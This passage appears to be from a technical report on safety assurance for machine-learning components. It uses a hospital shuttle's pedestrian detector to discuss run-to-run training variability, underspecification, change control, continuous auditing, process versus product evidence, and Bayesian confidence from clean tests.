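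Labels and undocumented choices come from people, so no software setting will control them. For example, an instruction to "keep the best copy" could mean the copy with the highest accuracy on the validation data or the one with the lowest loss, a finer measure of error, and these may be different copies. Pham and colleagues wanted to include networks from some earlier studies but couldn't, because the studies included only finished models and too little information to train them again.

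The person who writes the training procedure may not know that its implementation can make results vary between runs. When Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners in 2020, 84% were unaware of implementation causes or unsure whether they existed. Awareness has probably improved since.

### Same weights, same score, same behaviour

Two training runs can agree by producing identical weights, similar average scores, or similar behaviour on rare hazardous inputs. Runs with identical weights also agree in the other two ways, at least on the same hardware and software, but runs with similar average scores can still behave differently on rare inputs.

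Suppose 1 in 100 of the shuttle's encounters involves someone in a wheelchair. Detector A misses 0.5% of these people and detector B misses 5%. If B is slightly better at detecting everyone else, both can have an overall miss rate of 0.9 per 1,000 encounters, which meets the limit. A test of 3,000 encounters would include about 30 wheelchair users, and B would have about a 21% chance of detecting all 30.

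To measure how much real networks vary, Pham and colleagues trained six image-recognition networks in 144 sets of 16 runs, keeping the data, code, library versions and hardware the same within each set. For four of the networks, the table gives the largest accuracy gap they found between the best and worst runs in a set.

| Network | Gap with seeds left free (percentage points) | Gap with seeds fixed (percentage points) |
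|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, a very small network for handwritten digits | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| ResNet38 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10, the largest | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Fixing the seeds made the small network almost perfectly steady and had no detectable effect on the three larger ones. (A fifth network, LeNet5, did worse than any in the table. With free seeds, one run scored 99.0% and another 8.6%, which is below the 10% that guessing would achieve.)

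The gaps were much wider for single classes. With fixed seeds, the most accurate run of the largest network recognised 90.5% of the camels in the test set and the least accurate run recognised 38.1%. The difference is only 11 of 21 pictures, and it was the largest found among many classes and software versions. Still, as Pham and colleagues say, the class could be pedestrians, and inconsistent accuracy for that class could endanger people even when overall accuracy hardly changes.

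### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why models with the same score can behave differently. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The training data don't contain enough information to determine which of these models the pipeline returns, so the result depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

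For example, everyone in the shuttle's training films might be walking. One detector could learn to recognize people by their legs and another by their head and shoulders. Both would do equally well on test films of people walking, but only the second would detect a patient in a wheelchair with a blanket over their knees.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-50, 50 times with different seeds. On ordinary photographs its average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones, so a developer who picked the best of the 50 by its ordinary score would have been choosing more or less at random for performance on pixelated photographs.

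The pixelated images are an extreme case, since nobody would deploy a model that was right 20% of the time. The experiment on eye disease is closer to practice. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the final training stage. The versions scored similarly on familiar cameras, but their scores varied more on a type of camera that was absent from training. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but sampling error alone was unlikely to explain the difference. If a technician replaced the shuttle's camera, two detectors that had performed equally well might then perform differently.

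As a remedy, D'Amour and colleagues propose testing directly for the behaviour that matters. They describe three kinds of stress test: measuring performance separately for different groups, testing under changed conditions, and altering one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For the third kind, the shuttle's developer could film the same person with and without a blanket. Such tests only work for hazards somebody has thought of, and the developer has to repeat them for each new version.

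### What newer experiments add

Researchers have since found that the average scores of object detectors can be very repeatable. *Order Matters* (2026) describes four detectors, each trained with three seeds on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They scored around 50 out of 100, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.15. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), a detector trained five times on street scenes scored 51.46, plus or minus 0.82. These scores are averages over many objects, so a few more missed pedestrians would barely change them.

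Performance can vary more between training runs for rare cases. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) trained a network to recognise heart rhythms 20 times with different seeds. Each network received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it ranked patients with a rhythm above patients without it. The average score over all rhythms varied by 0.041, but the score for one rare rhythm ranged from 0.766 to 0.969. Every network was tested on the same 14 patients with that rhythm, so the difference comes from the networks, though it might shrink in a larger group of patients. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, but the pattern is consistent with the camel example.

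Rare events also make it hard to tell whether a new version is better. *MOVER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, compares two versions of a planner that had 29 and 18 collisions in 15,357 checks. That is a fall of more than a third, but chance would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time if the versions were equally good and the collisions independent.

### Replaying a training run exactly

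Developers can make repeated training runs produce identical weights. The popular library PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. *DASH* (2026) reports that industry increasingly treats deterministic training as standard practice for large language models, although it can reduce the amount of data processed per second by up to 37.9%.

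Getting the same weights on a different make of chip is harder. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, wrote their own versions of the basic operations so that every machine adds and rounds the same way. They used these to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, and published it with its code, all its training data and a copy saved every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches to the last bit. The whole run is too long for one person to repeat, so they want many volunteers to check different steps.

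This makes training take 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training, according to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method first checks whether rounding could have affected a result and does the slower exact calculation only where it might have. In a test of 200 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model, chips from AMD and NVIDIA produced identical weights. Each step took between 12% and 61% longer than without the method at the larger input sizes tested. A full training run has far more than 200 steps, so this is an early result.

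An exact replay is unusually strong process evidence. The shuttle's model development log is the team's own account of what it did. If an assessor picks 20 training steps at random, reruns them from the archive and gets the same weights, the archived films and code produced those steps. If the team had used an undisclosed batch of films in any of the 20, the weights would differ. A replay would not reveal wrong labels, because it would reproduce them. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the same idea to companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, though its main method needs the same type of chip and the same software.

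A replay also doesn't help much in predicting the next version. Shkolnikov points out that a fixed seed makes the randomness reproducible but leaves the result dependent on that seed. Suppose the developer can reproduce version 2.3 perfectly and then adds 200 films of the new uniforms. The calculation changes as soon as training reaches one of the new films. Because even a small disturbance can change the result, keeping the old seed is unlikely to make the new detector resemble the old one.

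Even a frozen model doesn't always give the same output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how large language models with the same weights, prompts and software can give different answers on different types or numbers of GPU. An evaluator who repeats a published test on other hardware may therefore get a different score. Engineers can prevent some of this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a language model that was made to give identical output 1,000 times in a row, which reduced throughput by about 61.5% at first and later by about 34%.

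A small chip that runs one fixed program is easier to control. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that the M1 chip's engine returned exactly the same bytes in 200 repeats of the same calculation. The shuttle's computer may well be equally consistent and still give slightly different results from the computer on which the developer ran the test. If a pedestrian scores 0.601 on the developer's computer and 0.599 on the shuttle's, and the detection threshold is 0.6, the shuttle misses someone whom the test counted as detected. Claim 5 of the shuttle's argument therefore cites a repeat of the test on the shuttle's own computer.

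### The detector trained five times

Suppose the developer trains the detector five times on the same films, changing only the seed. The five versions miss 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 encounters per 1,000. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.38. If the true miss rates follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next run is

1.0 ± 2.776 × 0.38 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 1.0 ± 1.16

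where 2.776 comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The upper end is about 2.2 misses per 1,000, more than twice the limit. The interval is wide partly because five runs are a small basis for estimating a standard deviation.

The lower end is about −0.2, but a miss rate can't be negative, so the distribution can't be exactly normal. If the logarithms of the miss rates were normally distributed instead, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 2.9. Five runs aren't enough to show which assumption is better.

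Coakley and Gundersen's experiments give some idea of how much the assumption matters. They trained each of their models 100 times. Of 28 sets of results for image classification, 12 departed detectably from a normal distribution, ten of them mildly. Forecasting models departed from it more often and had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs. For image models, a good average did not indicate a small spread between runs. However, they measured overall accuracy, and the rate of rare misses could easily be more skewed.

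The calculation also assumes that the developer knows each version's true miss rate, with no sampling error from the tests. A test on 3,000 films couldn't produce these figures, because each miss adds 0.33 per 1,000 to the measured rate. With 10,000 separate encounters per version, the counts would be 6, 8, 9, 11 and 16 misses, and five equally good detectors would produce a spread at least that wide about 21% of the time. The developer would need about 100,000 encounters per version to show clearly that most of the spread came from the training. Few developers could film that many, so most would have to rely partly on simulation.

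The developer can reasonably install the version that misses 0.6 per 1,000 if that figure is accurate, but 0.6 is the best of five results and doesn't represent what the process typically produces. The next retraining will probably give a rate nearer 1.0, and two of the five versions were over the limit. If the measurements contain sampling error, the best version's true miss rate is probably slightly higher than 0.6. An author who reuses that version's test record for a retrained model is making a substitution that depends on the side-claim that the two behave alike, which the developer's own figures contradict.

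A reviewer can still use the five runs to estimate, before the new version is tested, how likely it is to be over the limit. If the new version is equally likely to have any of the five miss rates, that chance is 40%. It falls to about 12% if the version then gets through 3,000 fresh encounters without a miss. A developer whose five versions had all missed between 0.3 and 0.5 per 1,000 would have started with a much lower chance of being over the limit.

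This developer should also expect many failed tests. The version that misses 0.6 per 1,000 will get through 3,000 encounters without a miss only about 17% of the time, and the other four will do so less often. A larger test that allows a few misses would be sensible. The developer could also try to narrow the spread, for example by adding films of the people whom some versions find and others miss, or run several versions together. Averaging the five street-scene detectors raised their score from about 51.5 to 54.3, although five networks need more computing power than one.

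### Approving changes in advance

A developer who retrains regularly needs rules for moving from one version to the next. Bloomfield and colleagues have a template for this. Its three main claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developer implements them adequately and deploys them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. They also list defeaters for these claims.

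The claim about infrastructure is the easiest to overlook. For the shuttle, it would cover the training computers, the software libraries and the script that loads a new model onto the shuttle. If an engineer updates a library, the next version of the detector may turn out differently even though nobody changed the detector itself. The template requires the author to argue that the developer can cope with such changes. That argument still assumes somebody notices them, which depends on configuration management.

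The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time, as long as it follows the plan and its usual device QMS.

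A similar plan for the shuttle might let the developer retrain the same network on new films from the same route. It would not cover a new camera or a night service. This is sensible because a regulator can think about the test before anyone has a new version to defend. But the regulator approves later versions without seeing them, so the acceptance test has to catch the bad ones. If the plan required 500 encounters without a miss, a detector that missed 2.2 per 1,000 would pass about one time in three. With 3,000 encounters, it would pass about once in 700 attempts.

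The plan also depends on the developer reporting every attempt and drawing new test films each time, and on the planned changes being the ones the shuttle turns out to need.

### Safety cases that update themselves

Some researchers want the safety case to change along with the model. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, argues that documents written by hand can't keep up with teams that deploy new models every week, and proposes replacing them with small machine-readable records. Each record states a property, the method used to measure it, the result, the conditions (such as the data set and library version), and a cryptographic hash that identifies the model file. When the team builds a new version, software collects the records, compares them with a policy, and releases or blocks the version.

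Version 2.4 of the shuttle's detector has a different hash from version 2.3, so a gate that requires a test record would keep it off the shuttle.

Zhao also sets rules for how a record changes when the team transforms or combines components. Some properties don't carry over directly, so a yes-or-no record can state whether a data set contains personal details, but a model trained on those details might memorise them and has to be measured instead. He suggests that if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, a cautious author might give the pair the lower score. That score can be too high, because if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, it could succeed as little as 40% of the time. Zhao says other rules may suit other ways of combining models, but someone has to choose the right one.

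Zhao built a prototype gate and tried it on one system, a language model that looks up documents before answering. The gate blocked versions of the system that broke its policy. It enforces whatever policy it contains, so it depends on the thresholds, measuring scripts and test data being right.

Automation can also hide repeated attempts. Suppose a pipeline retrains the shuttle's detector every night, and every version misses 1.6 encounters per 1,000. Each version has about a 0.8% chance of passing 3,000 fresh films without a miss, so the gate would release a detector that breaks the limit about once every four months. A person who had watched 120 versions fail would probably be suspicious if the next one passed, so the policy should count the failures too.

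### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

The European standards body ETSI has published a specification, TS 104 008, for assessing AI systems repeatedly while they are in use. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the process. The provider first collects the requirements that laws, standards and contracts place on its system, and turns them into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can check. Assessments then start on a schedule or after an event, such as a new model version or a change in the incoming data. The software gathers logs and test results, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status.

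The provider can review the results itself or share them with an outside auditor. Certification bodies can also use them, so that a certificate reflects the system's current behaviour. This would clearly serve the shuttle's hospital better than an ISO 9001 audit done before version 2.4 was trained.

However, the provider chooses the metrics and runs the assessment cycles even when someone else judges the results. If the provider measures only the average miss rate, an outside auditor may never learn about the wheelchair users. According to Help Net Security, the technical documentation and quality-management records draw on the same measurements. This keeps them consistent, but one faulty script could put the same error into all of them.

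Even frequent measurement can be slow to reveal that a retrained model is worse, because misses are rare. Suppose 50 people a day step in front of the shuttle, or 1,500 a month, and someone reviews the footage to find the misses. At exactly the permitted rate, there would be an average of 1.5 misses a month. The developer might set a trigger to investigate at four misses in a month, which would be reached in about 7% of months at that rate. If a retrained version missed people at twice the permitted rate, the trigger would be reached in only about 35% of months, so the shuttle could easily run for two or three months before anyone investigated.

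## Does a good development process show that the product is safe?

Misses are rare, so the hospital can't learn quickly from service records whether the shuttle's detector is good enough. The hospital could instead look at how the developer built the detector, on the theory that competent people who follow a rigorous process leave few dangerous faults in the product. Engineers have argued for decades about how far to trust that theory.

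The safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs (2024) separates process arguments from product arguments. Process arguments are used to show that the developer complied with requirements on how to do the work, and product arguments to explain how the design of this particular system controls each risk.

### What the inference needs

The step from "built to a rigorous process" to "has few dangerous failures" holds only if several other statements are true:

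1. The team followed the process on this product.
2. The requirements that the team worked to cover the hazards.
3. The reviews, tests and other activities catch dangerous faults.
4. A more rigorous process catches more of them.
5. The product is the kind of thing that people designed the process for.
6. Few faults mean few failures.

The number of faults in a program does not determine how often they affect people. A program can contain 500 faults that never affect anyone, or a single fault in code that it runs every morning.

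An auditor of the developer's quality management system (QMS) can check whether the team followed the process. Most of the debate is about the other five statements.

### The case for relying on process

Testers can't demonstrate very low failure rates before release. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, put the usual limit of what testing can show at one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, whereas the target for the most critical aircraft software is one failure in a billion flying hours. Regulators therefore rely instead on integrity levels, which set how rigorous the development must be.

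An article in the SCSC Newsletter describes how these levels acquired two meanings. Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced them because engineers thought that nobody could put a probability on design faults in software. Each level described how well a safety function had to avoid such faults and identified a suitable set of development methods. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the same levels. Level 3 now refers both to certain methods and, for a function that is rarely needed, to a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 that it fails when needed. The aircraft software standard DO-178B explicitly says that developing software to a level doesn't imply any failure rate, but the double meaning makes it easy to infer from the use of level 3 methods that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

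Another reason to look at the process is that one fault in it can affect many products. Suppose the shuttle developer's labelling instructions tell staff to ignore anyone who is sitting down. Detectors trained on those labels may learn to miss wheelchair users in every vehicle the company sells. A test could expose the problem in one detector, but correcting the instructions protects all the later ones.

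Some defect figures are also encouraging. Ladkin (2005) reports that he and three other specialists, including the York professor John McDermid, agreed in 2004 that good practice left fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code. Les Hatton, who followed his own strict procedures for C, achieved about 0.24 per 1,000 executable lines. However, the first figure is an agreement among four experts rather than a measurement, and someone who writes and follows strict procedures is probably a careful programmer anyway.

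Bloomfield and Guerra (2002) tried to calculate the number of remaining faults from the development process. Their "barrier model" treats each phase as a point where people introduce or catch faults. For example, if programmers introduce 100 faults, reviewers catch 60% of them and testers catch 70% of the rest, about 12 remain at release. Bloomfield and Guerra applied the model at a company that makes safety-critical systems, using two projects and data from many earlier ones. Such a model at least turns "our process is good" into a number that someone can compare with the faults found in service. But the number depends on people working as well as they did before. If hurried reviewers caught only 40% of the faults, 18 would remain.

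*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

### The record in civil aviation

Airliners are the best example in favor of rigorous processes. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure of verification, the work of showing that a system satisfies its safety requirements. Aircraft engineers achieved this with fairly elementary methods, mainly code reviews, static analysis (examining code without running it) and testing.

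Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to flaws in requirements validation, the process of checking that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a single sensor, and the engineers hadn't dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that sensor. The crashes could have happened even if a team had verified the software perfectly against its requirements.

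These claims are sweeping, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite no list of accidents to support them. The boundary between the two kinds of failure is also debatable. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly describe an Airbus A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993, killing two of the 70 people on board. The high-level requirement sensibly prohibited the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, from deploying in the air. In the detailed design, the software allowed the spoilers to deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It allowed the thrust reversers to deploy only if both main landing gears carried that weight.

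At Warsaw, the crew had banked the aircraft for a crosswind but met a tailwind, so it landed on one side, and its wheels slid on the wet runway without turning fast enough. The software therefore registered the aircraft as still flying. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly call this a requirements validation problem. But Bloomfield and Rushby define verification to include checking the system specification against the safety requirements, so another analyst might call it a verification failure.

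Aviation's safety record also depends on people other than software developers. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur began to give false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. When the backup failed too, the software went back to the first accelerometer, because a restart had erased the record of its fault. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned safely to Perth. The incident doesn't contradict Bloomfield and Rushby, because it wasn't an accident, but a driverless shuttle with a similar fault would have had no driver to take over.

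Aviation's safety record is good evidence for the industry's whole way of working, but much weaker evidence for any one rule in DO-178B, a standard for airborne software. Pilots, mechanics, backup systems and accident investigators also contribute to that record, and there is no comparison fleet of airliners with carelessly developed software.

### Do higher integrity levels produce safer software?

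In *Software Safety* (2001), McDermid looked for evidence that risk varies with integrity level. In a passage that Habli, Hawkins and Kelly quote, he concludes that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he says his assessment isn't conclusive. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly also quote the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who wrote in 2000 that the processes for each level came from value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim.

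Evidence that the levels work would be hard to find even if they did. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, point out that investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, that companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and that the required failure rates are extremely low. If one program failed once in ten million hours and another once in a billion, years of service might pass without a failure in either. The missing evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think that the levels don't work, but it is a good reason not to assign failure rates to them.

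In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby sums up the idea behind integrity levels: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". He also questions why developers at higher levels must produce more kinds of evidence. The usual but seldom stated reason is a belief that different methods fail independently. Engineers once hoped the same of n-version software, for which several teams write the same program separately, but the versions' failures turned out not to be independent. If the people who film, review and test the shuttle's detector all forget about wheelchairs, all three kinds of evidence will have the same gap.

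Strigini (2014) also lists the worry that prescriptive rules may encourage box-ticking and complacency. He views the criticism fairly positively because it has led engineers to improve techniques such as mathematical proof and deliberate fault injection.

### Anomalies in military avionics

The UK Ministry of Defence's static analysis programme provides one practical comparison of integrity levels. Andy German, of the defence company QinetiQ, describes its lessons in CrossTalk (2003), a US defence software journal. Analysts examined finished avionics programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code, with functions such as flight control, engine control and anti-skid braking.

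Some of the programs met DO-178B Level A, the most demanding level, and others met Level B. Level A requires extensive extra testing to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The analysts found no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels, and they found surprising amounts of dead code (code the program never uses) in both.

The choice of programming language made a much larger difference.

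| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 12.5, in automatically generated code |
| Pascal | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 25 | 4.8, in automatically generated code |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | 4 | Not given |

German's comparison of Levels A and B has serious limits. It doesn't give the number of programs or the anomaly rate at each level. The two levels are also adjacent, so the comparison doesn't cover software built with no particular care. Only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If the analysts had found 1,000 anomalies at each level, with 5 dangerous ones at Level A and 15 at Level B, the totals would match and the threefold difference in dangerous faults would be easy to overlook.

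The language figures also need caution, because nobody assigned languages to teams at random, and a company that chooses SPARK may be more careful in other ways. Still, if 1% of anomalies were dangerous in every language, a SPARK program of 100,000 lines would contain about 4 dangerous ones, and a C program of the same length would contain between 26 and 167. German also reports that independent code walkthroughs, in which people read the program together, find up to about 60% of the anomalies. His article doesn't support the difference between Levels A and B, but it does suggest that particular practices work. A reviewer would therefore learn more by asking which practices a developer used than by asking which level it worked to.

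### Injury rates in the oil industry

Hudson's *Safety Management and Safety Culture* has some data on outcomes rather than anomalies. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry called for systematic safety management and referred to the ISO 9000 family of quality standards. Oil companies then built safety management systems, often modelled on their quality systems.

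Hudson plots injuries that kept a worker off work, per million hours worked, from 1985 to 1999. The industry's rate fell, with a general improvement after 1989, when the management systems "began to bite". Shell, whose figures had been no better than average before 1985, improved earlier, in 1986, when it introduced safety principles based on the experience of the chemical company DuPont.

Hudson says that one can infer from the graph that management systems had an effect, but not prove it. There was no comparison group, and companies were changing how they handled injuries. An injured worker who would once have stayed at home might now come in and do restricted work, so the injury no longer counted. In one company, this accounted for a considerable part of the fall in the injury count. Injuries at work are also a poor guide to disasters, since a platform with few minor injuries can still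 explode.

The evidence base for safety certification as a whole was thin when Nair and colleagues reviewed it. One of their main conclusions was that the field needed more empirical research driven by industry and practitioners.

### How a safety case becomes paperwork

Product arguments can also become a box-ticking exercise. The author has to explain why this system is safe, but writing a safety case is itself a process, and people can complete it without thinking carefully about safety.

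Hudson recalls that companies had to write safety cases after industrial disasters in the 1970s, and that most of these documents sat unused. Auditors of that period checked whether a site had as many fire extinguishers as the law required, and so checked only indirectly whether it was safe. Cullen wanted the safety case to be a living document that people used in running the platform.

The best-known failure came later, with the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod. In their paper on the BIG argument, Habli and colleagues cite Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) as a warning that safety cases can degenerate into a bureaucratic exercise when people adopt the documents without the way of thinking behind them. The Nimrod safety case had the form of a product argument, since it covered one type of aircraft and its hazards, but the people who prepared it called the aircraft safe while many of the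 risks were still open.

An auditor who checked only that the Nimrod had a list of hazards and a signed report could have found both. To find the problem, somebody had to pick a hazard and ask what the engineers had done about it. The hospital's safety manager could check the shuttle's hazards in the same way. If the entry for "detector misses a person in fog" reads "to be reviewed", even a long safety case hasn't shown that the hazard is under control.

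### Giving process evidence the right job

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly describe an "inductive gap" between a good process and a required failure rate. The failure rate is how often the function will fail by chance, while confidence gained from a process concerns the limits of people's knowledge. A developer who substitutes one for the other has to justify doing so, and compliance with a standard doesn't provide that justification. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly want the assurance case to fill the gap with an explicit argument about the product that shows how each piece of evidence supports a particular safety function.

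Process evidence still supports that argument, because a rigorous process makes its outputs, such as test results and proofs, more trustworthy. Weaver and colleagues had earlier divided safety evidence into three types along these lines. Direct evidence shows that the software meets a safety goal, as the shuttle's record of 3,000 encounters does. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for example that competent testers tested the delivered version. Reinforcement evidence, such as the service history of existing systems, extends the direct evidence to a more demanding goal.

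On this view, most process evidence is backing evidence. It can make a good test record more convincing, but it cannot replace a missing one.

Some researchers would put more weight on evidence about the product itself. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford argue that software needs tests similar to those used to certify baby walkers, which are precisely defined and have measurable outcomes. Such tests would suit the shuttle's limit of 1 miss in 1,000. A complete set would be harder to define for a flight-control system, which can fail in many more ways than a baby walker. In *Software Certification*, Kelly (2014) observes that some people rely only on standards, even though there is no consensus among them, while some who write assurance cases ignore the experience that standards contain. He thinks it sensible to combine the two.

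The "4+1" principles are an attempt at such a combination. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly drew them from what software safety standards and best practice have in common across industries.

| Principle | Case | Question about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards | Some infusion pumps read one keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100 | Does any requirement cover people in wheelchairs? |
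| 2. Keep the intent of those requirements when breaking them into detail | The Airbus at Warsaw | Does every detection counted as a success leave time to brake? |
| 3. Satisfy the requirements | Inadequate testing contributed to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 | Did version 2.3 pass its test? |
| 4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | The Boeing 777 from Perth | What does the detector do after its computer restarts? |
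| 4+1. Match confidence to the software's contribution to risk | The Sizewell B nuclear power station | Would anything else stop the shuttle? |

The last principle has an unusual number because it applies to each of the other four. It also concerns the rigour of the process. Sizewell B has a computerised system to protect the reactor and a separate hard-wired one. The engineers judged that the two would fail independently, so they could accept less rigorous evidence for the software. The Boeing 777 has no such backup if its primary flight computer fails, so its developers used triple redundancy and some mathematical proofs.

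Hawkins, Habli and Kelly judge the trustworthiness of a piece of evidence by the independence and competence of the people who produced it, the methods and tools they used, and the level of audit and review. The process presumptions behind the shuttle's test record cover much the same things. Under the 4+1 principles, how thoroughly the hospital checks them would depend on the risk. It might accept a relabelled sample of the films if a second sensor could stop the shuttle, but relabelling all 3,000 would be easier to justify if the detector were the only protection.

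The principles don't settle McDermid's question, because they come from standards and practice rather than data on outcomes. Matching rigour to risk still assumes that extra rigour gives extra confidence. But this assumes less than setting a failure rate for each integrity level, and an author can defend it one technique at a time, for example by pointing out that relabelling more films finds more wrong labels.

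### What carries over to machine learning

Aviation's verification methods work poorly for learned models, which Bloomfield and Rushby point out are hard to specify and verify. Hazard analysis and requirements validation do carry over to the shuttle, because its purpose and route are known. But Bloomfield and Rushby blame aircraft accidents on failures in these activities, so the parts of aviation's process that are most useful to the detector's developer have a worse record than verification.

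The records of a network's development may also be incomplete. A developer that starts from weights another company trained may have no records of that company's data, labels or tests. Weaver and colleagues noted a similar gap in the older standards, which didn't deal adequately with off-the-shelf software.

Even with complete records, an assessor can't distinguish between two products of the same process. The five versions of the shuttle's detector shared a training procedure, staff and films, so a process argument would be equally strong for each, although two were over the limit.

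The detector needs a process argument less than flight-control software does. Testing can show whether it meets a limit of 1 miss in 1,000, so process evidence can support the test results instead of replacing them. This would change if the hospital required a limit of 1 miss in 10 million.

When engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding another to compensate, such as a simple guard that monitors the system while it runs. The shuttle could carry a laser scanner that triggers the brakes whenever anything solid is too close. Its program might be short enough for the code reviews and static analysis that have worked well in aviation. The developer would still have to show that fog doesn't blind the scanner and the camera at the same time.

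Showing whether AI process standards lead to safer products requires field data, and the rules are too new to have produced much. Article 17 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare accidents involving high-risk systems before and after it takes effect.

A direct comparison of products could start sooner, but it would have to be large. If detectors from developers with a certified QMS missed 0.5 encounters per 1,000 and other detectors missed 1, researchers would need about 47,000 independent encounters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if developers within a group varied. They would also have to account for selection, since careful developers may be more likely to seek certification. Following the same developers before and after certification would help with this, if an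 outsider counted the misses. Otherwise, a developer could appear to improve by narrowing its definition of an encounter, much as restricted work kept injuries out of the oil industry's statistics.

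## How much does doubt about the process lower confidence in the case?

Nobody has the field data to say how much a certified process is worth in general. But a reviewer who puts a number on a particular doubt can work out how far it should lower their confidence in one case. For the shuttle, a 5% chance that the test record is worthless cuts confidence in the detector's claim from 95% to about 90%. Further testing by the same people using the same methods can't raise that confidence above 95%.

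### Turning clean tests into a degree of belief

The shuttle's 95% came from the 5% chance that a detector exactly at the limit would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss. How strongly someone should believe the claim also depends on their prior, which is what they believed about the miss rate before the test. The simplest is a uniform prior, under which every miss rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

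The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The encounters are independent, and each has the same chance p of a miss.
- The filmed encounters are representative of those to come.
- The reviewer's prior is uniform.
- The record is genuine, with the right model, the right films and a correct count.

A detector with miss rate p gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Under a uniform prior, the reviewer's belief in each miss rate after a clean test is proportional to this probability. Confidence that p is at most 0.001 is therefore the area under the curve from 0 to 0.001, divided by the area from 0 to 1:

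[(1 − 0.999^(n+1)) / (n + 1)] ÷ [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 − 0.999^(n+1)

This reaches 95% at 2,994 encounters, so the developer's 3,000 are just enough. It would take 4,602 to reach 99%.

A uniform prior is very pessimistic, because it implies that the average detector misses half the people in its path. A reviewer might instead expect 1 miss in 1,000 on average, with low rates more likely than high ones. With a standard prior of that kind (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999), confidence in the claim is 63% before the test and 98% after it. A reviewer who used the miss rates of the five trained versions as a prior would have only 88% confidence after the test. The choice of prior can therefore change the final confidence by several percentage points, even with no doubt about the process.

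### A record that might be void

Now suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the record is void, perhaps because nobody can show which version of the model produced it. Assume that a void record counts for nothing, and that the 5% is the reviewer's doubt after seeing the clean result. If v is the chance that the record is void, then

confidence = (1 − v) × (1 − 0.999^(n+1))

For the shuttle this is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. (Strictly, a void record would leave the uniform prior's 0.1% confidence in the claim, which is too small to matter here.)

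| Chance that the record is void | Confidence after 3,000 clean encounters | Confidence after 10,000 clean encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 76.0% | 80.0% |

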